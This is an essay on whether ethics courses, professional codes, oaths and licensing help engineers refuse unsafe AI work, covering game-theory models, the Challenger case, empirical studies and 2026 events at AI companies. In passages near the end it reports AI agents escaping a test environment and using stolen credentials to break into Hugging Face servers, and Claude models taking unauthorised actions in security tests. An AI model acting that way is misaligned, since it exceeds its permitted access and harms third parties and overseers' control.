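A course changes engineers one at a time, but what an engineer achieves by refusing unsafe work depends on her colleagues. If her manager can give the work to someone else, she loses her job and the company releases the system anyway. If nobody will do it, the company has to fix the system first. People who want codes, oaths or licences for AI developers hope these will get engineers to refuse together.

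### The lone objector

Suppose any one of ten engineers could finish an unsafe release alone. The release costs each of them 4 points, because they care about the people it could hurt. An engineer who agrees to do the work gets a bonus worth 1 point. One who refuses while a colleague agrees loses her job, which costs her another 10. They all have to answer before they know what the others will say, so each engineer faces these results:

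| | All nine colleagues refuse | At least one colleague agrees |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | −14 |
| She agrees | −3 | −3 |

Everyone does best if all ten engineers refuse, and then nobody gains by changing her mind. But with these numbers, refusing is worth the risk only if an engineer thinks there is a better than 79% chance that all nine colleagues will refuse too. If they decide independently, she has to be more than 97% sure that each of them will refuse.

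A good ethics course might make her care twice as much about the people at risk. She would then refuse if she thought there was more than a 61% chance that all her colleagues would refuse too, which still means being about 95% sure of each one. The course would help, but she mostly needs to know what her colleagues will do.

Trust isn't enough if one of the ten hardly cares. An engineer who loses only half a point from the release comes out ahead by taking the bonus, even when the other nine refuse, and she can defeat them all by herself. Stopping her takes a penalty. (AI companies that would slow down if their rivals did are in a similar position.)

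### A code that engineers can rely on

The philosopher Michael Davis offered an answer in his 1991 essay "Thinking Like an Engineer". He thinks of a professional code as a convention that lets each member rely on the rest. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, a teaching module, set out much the same argument:

1. Employers sometimes ask engineers for work that is profitable but puts other people in danger.
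2. Without a code, an engineer can object only as a private person. Her employer can treat her scruples as a personal weakness and find someone who doesn't have them.
3. If putting public safety first is part of being an engineer, her replacement will object too.
4. So every engineer gains when engineers in general follow the code.
5. An engineer who breaks it to protect her job is using an excuse that she couldn't accept from the others.

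Davis writes in *Ethics and engineering* that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defence, because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede, however, that if engineers didn't actually follow the code, it would be a "dead letter" and an engineer would have to rely on her private judgement.

Davis's main case was the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching the next morning. The O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints had eroded on earlier flights, worst on the coldest one, and engineers had barely tested them below 40°F (4°C). Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. The Space Center pressed Thiokol to reconsider, and Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager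 rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Davis thinks Lund let down every engineer who had helped build the practice of putting safety first. Lund's reasons were his job and Thiokol's contract. If those were good enough, any engineer could use them, and nobody could count on a colleague's support.

This account of what Lund owed his engineers is persuasive, but his refusal alone could have stopped the launch. The Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and the vice-president who had to sign the approval would do so only if Lund agreed. The engineers had also refused together, as the convention requires, and their managers overruled them. A convention among engineers is not enough if the person with the final say can disregard it.

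The codes of the time would not have given Lund a clear answer either. They required engineers to put the safety of "the public" first, and he might have wondered whether that included astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's customer. Davis proposed counting people as part of the public when they lack the information, training or time to protect themselves from what the engineer does. By this test the astronauts were part of the public, because nobody had told them about the O-rings. The test would also cover the stranger whose private files an AI assistant forwards.

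### Ladd's objection to codes

Another philosopher, John Ladd, had argued in 1980 that the idea of a code of ethics rests on a confusion. He thought ethics consists of open-ended reasoning and argument, so a committee can't settle an ethical question by voting on it. If the committee attaches penalties to its answer, it has made something more like a law. Ladd also thought that codes make professionals complacent and distract them from larger questions about what their profession does to society.

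Ladd's argument about the nature of ethics assumes that a code must be more than Davis needs it to be. Drivers didn't learn to keep to the right through moral reasoning, but once everyone relies on the rule, it is wrong to ignore it. An engineer who wants her colleagues' support can use a rule like that whether or not philosophers call it ethics.

The complaint about complacency is harder to answer. A code could require an engineer to report every failed test, and she could do so for years without asking whether her company should be building the system at all.

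A profession can also agree on the wrong rule. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made protecting the client's or employer's interest an engineer's first professional obligation. Its duties to the public were mostly about describing engineering accurately. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, notes that Davis judges engineering largely by the codes engineers have written for themselves. This is risky, because engineers could have followed the early codes perfectly and done little for public safety.

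Later codes put the public first, but engineers who broke them seldom faced serious consequences. Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote that engineering societies generally did not enforce their codes, and that most American engineers had no licence to lose. An engineer who broke the code mainly risked a bad conscience and the low opinion of people who knew what she had done.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

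In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM's code of ethics on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. A randomly chosen 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

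Participants then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma. The researchers adapted some from programmers' posts on an online forum and others from an older study of business students. The topics included collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and taking an employer's code home. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. Excluding two students who had not spent time on the page with the code did not change this. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

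The study could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference had to be about 27 percentage points or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option. But with 11 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large roughly one time in four.

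The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company. So the experiment tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general reminder about ethics when people say what they would do in an imaginary job. Participants risked no penalty and had no colleagues whose behaviour the code might have made more predictable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Davis's convention or about a code with sanctions.

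Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the study knew that the ACM had a code. This is a problem for the view that programmers already have such a convention, because an engineer can hardly count on her colleagues to follow a document that most of them have never heard of.

Studies of codes in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. In a 2008 experiment on a different kind of moral reminder, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a later task. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 4,600 participants, in a study published in 2018, they did not find this effect.

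Enforcing a code may matter more than simply having one. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and two colleagues combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices in organisations. Having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for other features of the organisation, but people made fewer unethical choices where they believed their employer enforced its code. This is a correlation, though, and honest companies may be more likely to enforce their codes.

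McNamara and colleagues also asked students if they recognised any news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. Perhaps knowing how the story ended put them off, in which case teaching such stories might help, or perhaps students who follow them already care more about ethics.

### Would an oath help?

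An oath adds a personal commitment to a code. Canadian engineering graduates have taken one since 1925, in a private ceremony with a text by Rudyard Kipling, and they receive an iron ring worn on the little finger of the working hand. According to a popular legend, the first rings were made from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. The legend seems to be false, but it illustrates the ring's purpose, which is to remind engineers of their responsibility. The ring gives the wearer no legal authority. Engineers who take responsibility for Canada's bridges also need a provincial licence, so it is hard to tell what the ring adds.

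Several people have proposed something similar for AI. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* suggests a "Hinton Oath", a name that recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Its author recited the doctors' oath beside a son who was entering medicine, and wants AI engineers to feel the same connection to something larger than their current project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that critics call the idea too simplistic to be useful.

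Oaths can affect behaviour, at least briefly. In a 2024 study, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths tested raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. This is better evidence than the ACM experiment provides for codes, since real money was at stake. But the players took the oath just before choosing whether to evade tax, whereas an engineer who takes one at graduation may not face a serious test for ten years.

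A public oath might also help with the lone objector's problem, because engineers could see which of their colleagues had taken it. Under one proposal, technologists would sign online and receive a digital badge for their profiles. An engineer who saw nine badges in her team would have more reason to expect those nine colleagues to refuse. Her manager could still give the work to someone who had never sworn, and only a compulsory licence would prevent that.

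### Two proposals for a licence

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) report that developers often ask them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over work they consider unethical. In their main example, a company's hiring tool turns out to discriminate against minorities, and correcting this may make the tool perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them.

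Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because the personal disadvantage is too great. Guidelines don't solve the dilemma, and neither does adding an ethicist to the team, because the ethicist works for the same company. The researchers want to make AI development a single licensed profession modelled on medicine. A developer could then refuse unethical work with little fear of being replaced, since every possible replacement would have to follow the same code. They think this would also solve the problem between rival companies, because none of them could find anyone to do the unethical work.

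Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, developed a more detailed plan. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. The two proposals compare as follows:

| | Strümke and colleagues | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence? | Developers of medium-risk and high-risk AI | People who build commercial AI products, but not academic researchers or open-source volunteers |
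| Who sets the standards? | National organisations of AI developers | A federal board of engineers and lay members, together with professional associations |
| What happens to offenders? | They can lose their licence | The board investigates complaints and can fine, retrain, suspend or strike off an engineer |
| What about ethics courses? | Following the profession's code replaces formal training in ethical methods | AI degrees should require courses on the risks of the technology |

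As the last row shows, Strümke and colleagues expect the profession to provide much of what others want from ethics courses, while Sharma sees education as one step towards a licence.

Sharma mainly argues that a licence would take power from companies. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently, and an AI engineer could likewise refuse an order that would be malpractice to obey. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to issue such orders. Engineers could insist on discussing safety problems with people at other companies, because the profession would need that information to write its standards. They could also keep their licence if they left to start a rival company. According to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic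 Oath for AI*, a witness brought up the plan at a US Senate subcommittee hearing.

In the example with ten engineers, agreeing to the unsafe work earns a bonus worth 1 point and saves a job worth 10. The expected penalty for agreeing therefore has to exceed 11 points to make refusal the better choice even when a colleague agrees. If losing a licence is a loss of 40 points, because the engineer can't work in the field again, the board has to catch and strike off more than 27.5% of offenders. That figure is the same whether or not the engineer cares about strangers, since a colleague's work will harm them whatever she does.

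Once engineers expect one another to refuse, a much smaller penalty is enough to deter them from agreeing. The indifferent engineer, who gained half a point by agreeing when the others refused, would refuse too if the expected penalty were more than half a point. A shared code combined with a modest penalty could therefore be enough, though neither would be alone.

Medicine, the model for both proposals, has a mixed record. In the 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, repeatedly raised concerns about how many babies were dying after heart surgery there. Operations continued for years after his first warnings, and he eventually left for Australia. Doctors' codes and licences did not protect him. But in 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital trust's chief executive, who was also a doctor.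 Working as a manager did not release the chief executive from his duties as a doctor, which is the rule Davis wanted for Lund.

### Objections to a licence for AI engineers

A board can't punish bad practice unless it knows what good practice is. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard yet, because the field is young and its members disagree. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create the profession, because doing so would force engineers to work out standards. She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that even incomplete standards can forbid the worst conduct.

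This is convincing for a few basic rules, such as not inventing test results or hiding a known fault, but less so for decisions about training a new model. Sharma admires the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. If a code for AI engineers took as long and was finished in December 2026, work on it would have started before ChatGPT existed.

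Disagreement also weakens the protection for objectors. In malpractice cases, courts usually judge professionals by what competent colleagues do, and Sharma welcomes the protection this gives to reasonable minority opinions. But it also means that a company whose engineer refuses to train a model can look for a licensed engineer with a more relaxed view. If the whole field takes a risk, courts may even count taking it as normal care.

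Insiders might also take control of the board. Professions have used licensing to keep out competitors, and nearly a third of American workers are now in licensed occupations. Some of the rules are hard to defend, such as those that require cosmetologists to train, on average, for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Sharma answers that such examples don't discredit all licensing, and that half of a board's members could come from outside the occupation. The US Supreme Court also ruled in 2015 that a dental board run by dentists could face antitrust claims when the state did not supervise it properly.

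With AI, the bigger danger is probably a board that is too lenient. Few people understand how to train the most capable models, and many of them work for or own shares in the companies the board would have to restrain. Sharma acknowledges that American medical boards lack money and staff and tolerate poor care as a result. She would fund the AI board generously and perhaps let a separate agency enforce its standards. If AI boards were as weak as the medical ones, they might never catch enough offenders to deter engineers.

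Companies could also move the work abroad. A government could partly prevent this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in its market, wherever the company built it. The United States does something similar in aviation by certifying foreign repair stations that service American airliners. But the requirement would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally, or one that put the model online for anyone to download.

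A frontier model is the work of hundreds of people, so it may be unclear whose licence is at stake. Building engineers deal with this by having one licensed person put a seal on the drawings and take responsibility for them. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, although a steel fabricator had proposed the fatal change to the design. Someone could seal an AI model in the same way, but they might just be a scapegoat, because they couldn't check the model the way an engineer can calculate whether a steel rod will hold. Nobody can yet calculate how a large model will behave in every situation.

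Sharma's exemption for research is also a problem. It makes sense for a doctoral student with a small model, but some of the most worrying events at AI companies have occurred before anyone sold a product. The unauthorised actions by Claude models in summer 2026 happened in security tests, and OpenAI's model escaped from a test environment. A licence for frontier AI would have to cover training and testing as well as sales.

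Engineers who refuse together can stop a project only while the company needs them. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built from Claude already design and run some training experiments, and an AI system has no licence that could be revoked. A rule that a licensed person must approve each training run would keep someone in a position to refuse, but the company would have far fewer people to persuade.

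### The software licence that few people wanted

The debate over licensing software engineers is decades old, as Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. Texas began licensing them as professional engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed the idea, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The IEEE, an electrical engineers' institute, and other organisations helped develop a national examination, which the council of American engineering licensing boards first offered in 2013.

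By 2018, only 81 people had taken the examination over five sessions, in a country with more than a million software developers. The council announced that it would stop offering the examination after April 2019 because there were too few candidates.

Most developers had no reason to apply for the licence. American states generally don't require one to engineer products for a manufacturer, and software companies seldom asked for it. Candidates usually needed an engineering degree, several years of supervised experience and a pass in an earlier exam on general engineering, which many good programmers had never studied. The licence also didn't protect a developer who objected, because her employer could replace her with any of the million developers who didn't have one.

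The failure of the American examination is evidence against a voluntary licence. A compulsory one might have worked better, but legislators would have to impose it on an industry that can resist. Canadian provinces restrict who may use the title "engineer", and technology companies complained that this made recruiting harder. Alberta changed its law in 2023 so that people could call themselves software engineers without a licence.

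## Can engineers act on their values inside AI companies?

Few AI engineers have a licence or a professional board to support them, so what they can do about a concern depends mostly on their employer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. This work involves finding and reducing harms from a company's AI products through tests, documentation and review.

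### More awareness, but little time or training

In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Awareness has grown since then. Twenty-six people interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought their field had started to take AI ethics more seriously. Some companies now routinely test their products for unfair results, which used to depend on one motivated person insisting on it.

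However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that people who do this work lack knowledge or training, and more than 120 report that companies give it low priority compared with developing and releasing products. At least 81 studies must therefore report both problems, so the review supports both training and structural reform. The two problems also make each other worse. An engineer who knows how to test a model for bias can't do it properly in the two days before a launch, and an untrained engineer with two free months may still misread the results.

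Much of the missing knowledge is technical. In one study, people tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on sex, although someone's sex can often be predicted from other data. In another, people ran every fairness test in a software toolkit without understanding the tests, then used the results to justify their model. A course in moral philosophy wouldn't prevent the first mistake. The second involves some wishful thinking as well as ignorance, so teaching only statistics might not prevent it.

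The organisational complaints are mostly about staff, time and money. Responsible AI teams often work within schedules and budgets set by product teams, and managers resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Small companies that are struggling to survive have even less time for this work. Many employees win support by pointing to the law, and companies have written policies and hired specialists in anticipation of regulation.

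These counts measure how often researchers heard a complaint, not how much harm the problem causes. Interviews were the main method, and people who skipped a test may blame a deadline or a lack of training rather than admit they didn't care. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. So the review is good evidence that both problems are common, but it can't show how much either remedy would help. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people judge this kind of work, though the review's conclusions are unfavorable to the industry.

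### Concern without power

Some researchers think training is the wrong remedy. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. Everyone they interviewed fitted a pattern that they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers had noticed possible harms and often wanted to do something about them, but five mechanisms kept their concern from affecting the product:

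- **Fragmented responsibility.** Engineers who work on the deeper layers of a system are a long way from the people who use it.
- **Compliance instead of judgement.** Companies leave ethics to software tools and checklists.
- **Misaligned incentives.** Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- **Financial pressure.** Commercial demands gradually wear down engineers' ethical motivation.
- **Mismatched skills.** Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements that they lack the training to make.

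In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Vlasceanu explains that the engineers she interviewed care about ethics and know the risks, but that raising concerns hurts them professionally. She and her colleagues conclude that more ethics training "will not fix this". They want changes to incentives, multidisciplinary teams, and clearer accountability among the companies that supply parts of an AI system.

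The fifth mechanism fits this conclusion badly. If engineers have to make judgements without the necessary training, some training ought to help. Even if companies gave those judgements to someone else, such as an ethicist on the team, somebody would still have to notice when a technical choice needs the ethicist's attention, and that will usually be the engineer making the choice. The findings support the weaker claim that training won't be enough while the other four mechanisms remain.

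The interviews also can't show that training makes no difference, because the researchers didn't compare trained and untrained engineers. Cech and Finelli made that comparison in their survey and found that trained engineers were more likely to act, though other things could explain the gap. One engineer in the Manchester study thought all the concerns were valid but said that "none of them get raised". Engineers may stay silent because they fear the consequences or because they don't know whom to tell.

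Other researchers doubt that engineers care as much as they say. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) found, contrary to its interviewers' expectations, that most of the people it studied who work with AI rarely reasoned from values such as fairness. They relied more on the law, company policy and normal business practice, and some saw AI as a neutral tool whose users were responsible for any harm. Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie went further in a 2025 paper, "Excuses, Excuses". They argue that the culture of AI engineering itself allows developers to disengage from ethics, according to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*. If they are right, some of the barriers engineers describe may be excuses, and interviews are a poor way to tell which.

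### Reaching engineers who see no problem

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with reluctant developers, gives some direct evidence. The researchers began by observing a technology organisation that was trying hard to introduce responsible AI work. Its specialists wrote templates, ran training and coached the data scientists, who mostly ignored them. Whatever their incentives, the data scientists plainly lacked awareness of possible harms. When asked about such harms, one replied immediately that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

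The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about biased AI no longer had much effect on people who thought their own products were harmless. They built a system that uses a language model to write short fictional stories about harm from an engineer's own product. These "sticky stories" were meant to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one, software that schedules repairs keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

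The researchers recruited 29 people who build AI systems, using advertisements about evaluating models in general to avoid attracting only ethics enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms from their own project twice, first without stories and then with at least two. The researchers randomly assigned participants either sticky stories or more ordinary ones of similar length. A language model wrote both kinds.

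| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm identified in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant began by saying they didn't really believe in responsible AI, and spent two minutes on the first task without writing anything down. After reading the sticky stories, they called one scenario very implausible, but then realised that a code-writing tool could work worse on projects that weren't in English.

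Time and the number of categories are imperfect measures of thought. Participants could ask for extra stories, so they spent some of the additional time reading, and reading an example of a harm makes it easier to think of that category just afterwards. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking training data more carefully, while none of the three from the other group had changed anything specific. This is encouraging, but people who had made changes had more reason to reply.

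Most of the changes they described were ones a small team could make without persuading senior managers. The five participants who already promoted responsible AI showed little difference between the two kinds of story, although five is too few to prove much. So training may be most useful for people who would never choose an ethics course, and for decisions that engineers control themselves. It would help much less when an engineer needs her manager's agreement to delay a launch.

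Engineers may also make fewer of those small decisions as coding agents take over more of the programming. An agent may choose between two people's interests without pointing this out. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) recommends research on whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work with such agents. If they do, an engineer could have good training and a sympathetic manager and still miss an ethical issue.

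### When everyone already cares

People who share a moral purpose can still disagree about what it requires. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Most of them had joined this work to stop exploitation, so indifference and greed are less plausible explanations for any disagreement among them than they would be at an ordinary technology company.

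Privacy meant different things to people who could each honestly claim to be protecting victims. One organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be victims, on the assumption that an abuser could be watching the screen. It therefore didn't ask users to create accounts, stored no internet addresses, and included a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who searched the dark web for traffickers thought that strict data protection got in the way of rescuing people, and was willing to use whatever personal data would help.

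Principles change meaning when a police officer, a charity worker or a programmer applies them, so Do-Ngoc and Carmel think it is misleading to describe the problem as a "gap" between agreed principles and what people do. An engineer's professional background also affects what she notices. One participant, who analysed visa and travel records, had almost nothing to say when asked whether the method could lead to racial profiling. Another, who also built tools for police but had an academic background, worried about biased data and about where to draw the line between trafficking and illegal immigration. Education is a plausible explanation for the difference, but two people are too few to show that it was the cause.

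The study also distinguishes people who couldn't act on their values from people who thought ethics was someone else's responsibility. One developer wanted to work closely with the intended users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but lost motivation because the fellowship funding the project provided no money or contacts for this. Another argued that whoever applies a technology is responsible for its ethics, because its creator can't know how people will use it. More money would have helped the first developer but not the second, who would have to change their view of the job.

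### People hired to raise concerns

Companies can also employ ethics specialists to raise concerns. They have better training in ethics than most engineers and more time for the work, so their experience is a fair test of whether knowledge is enough. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes technology workers who had to bring ethics into product development and found that company policy had little connection to practice. They often had to win support for each change themselves, at some personal risk.

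*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of several cases, distinguishes between having visible ethics staff and giving them influence over decisions. Companies rarely told anyone to ignore ethics. The obstacles were mostly structural, since reviewers lacked authority or became involved too late to affect a product about to launch. An ethics course for the reviewers would not give them more authority or involve them earlier.

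Such jobs may also be disappearing. Deb Donig, who tracks hiring in what she calls "responsible tech", reports that ethics-focused roles fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew. These are shares of a changing total, so they don't show how many ethicists lost their jobs. Some of the new compliance staff may have more power than the ethicists did, because a company can ignore advice more easily than the law.

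### Frontier AI companies in autumn 2026

Deng and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied these questions inside frontier AI companies. Much of the evidence comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs or talked to journalists, and they are unlikely to be typical of the staff.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the danger. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The resignation helped start a public argument, but there is no clear sign that it changed Anthropic's plans.

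By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after researchers raised concerns, so people inside the company could sometimes influence a release. It is less clear whether Robinson's departure affected controls that were already changing.

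OpenAI had meanwhile dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that they had broken its rules on confidential information. OpenAI also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He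 replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't explain in detail what the three had done.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

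The dismissals could affect safety whoever is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. If people can be fired for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what the rules are. A cautious employee might then stop talking to outside evaluators, even when the company wants her to talk to them. OpenAI could reduce this danger by publishing clear rules about what staff may share, which would also make it easier to punish real leaks.

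The letter also mentions "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The petition came first, but that doesn't prove it influenced them. Still, a company can replace three researchers much more easily than 394, and each signature shows other employees that they wouldn't be objecting alone.

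*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

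These answers left the companies free to decide for themselves. But the report makes it hard to believe that engineers at frontier companies only need to be taught that AI is dangerous. Many of them seem to believe it already, and disagree about what to do.

### Should people who care about safety leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who led the team behind the international safety report, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice raises the question of whether a conscientious engineer does more good inside a company she distrusts or outside it.

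Engineers have good reasons to leave AI companies. Someone who stays to do safety research may speed up the race she is worried about, as Critch warned. Her presence may also reassure customers and politicians more than it should. Commercial pressure may gradually change her motivation, which was one of the five mechanisms in the Manchester study, and if she owns valuable shares in her employer, she has a strong incentive to believe it is behaving well. If she left, she could work for a regulator or an independent evaluator and speak more freely.

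The best reason for engineers to stay at an AI company is the access it gives them. If the company doesn't release its strongest models, outsiders can study them only with its permission. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". An engineer who leaves keeps her knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly, and confidentiality agreements may stop her from sharing the most important parts.

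Her effect also depends on who replaces her. Suppose nobody else is looking for a certain dangerous fault, and she would catch and report it 60% of the time, while her likely replacement would do so 50% of the time. If that person replaces her, the chance that it gets reported falls by 10 percentage points. If the company can't find anyone suitable and leaves the job empty, the chance falls by 60 points. The loss per person is therefore probably larger when many engineers leave together, because the company soon runs out of good candidates.

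The economist Albert Hirschman described a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI before. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who said that Aleksander Mądry had at one point been the only person there with a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI then moved him to another job.

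A mass departure could still make AI safer if the company needed its safety staff to continue. Where a law or a firm company rule forbids a release without proper tests, losing the people who can run those tests delays the release. Without such a rule, the company can release the model with weaker tests, leaving everyone worse off than if the staff had stayed. So Bengio's advice is stronger where safety rules are binding. Whether it is right may also depend on the person. A researcher who can block a release has more reason to stay than one whose reports nobody reads. Either could decide in advance what would make her resign, before her salary and friendships make the decision harder.

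The choice isn't always permanent either. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. People who move between companies and evaluators can bring expertise to both, if the company doesn't treat contact with outsiders as a betrayal.

### What the law protects

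Engineers who want to report a danger without losing their jobs need some protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job on an OpenAI safety team that year, and the reason is disputed. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi summarises his account that he had shared a memo about poor cybersecurity with the board, and that the company later told him it wouldn't have fired him without the memo. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, and it denied that raising his concerns had led to his dismissal.

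California now protects some employees who report dangers, even when no other law has been broken. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let staff report such concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give anyone who does so monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

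The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who comes across a danger by chance may not qualify. To be protected, employees must also report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not protect a researcher who told METR more than her employer allowed.

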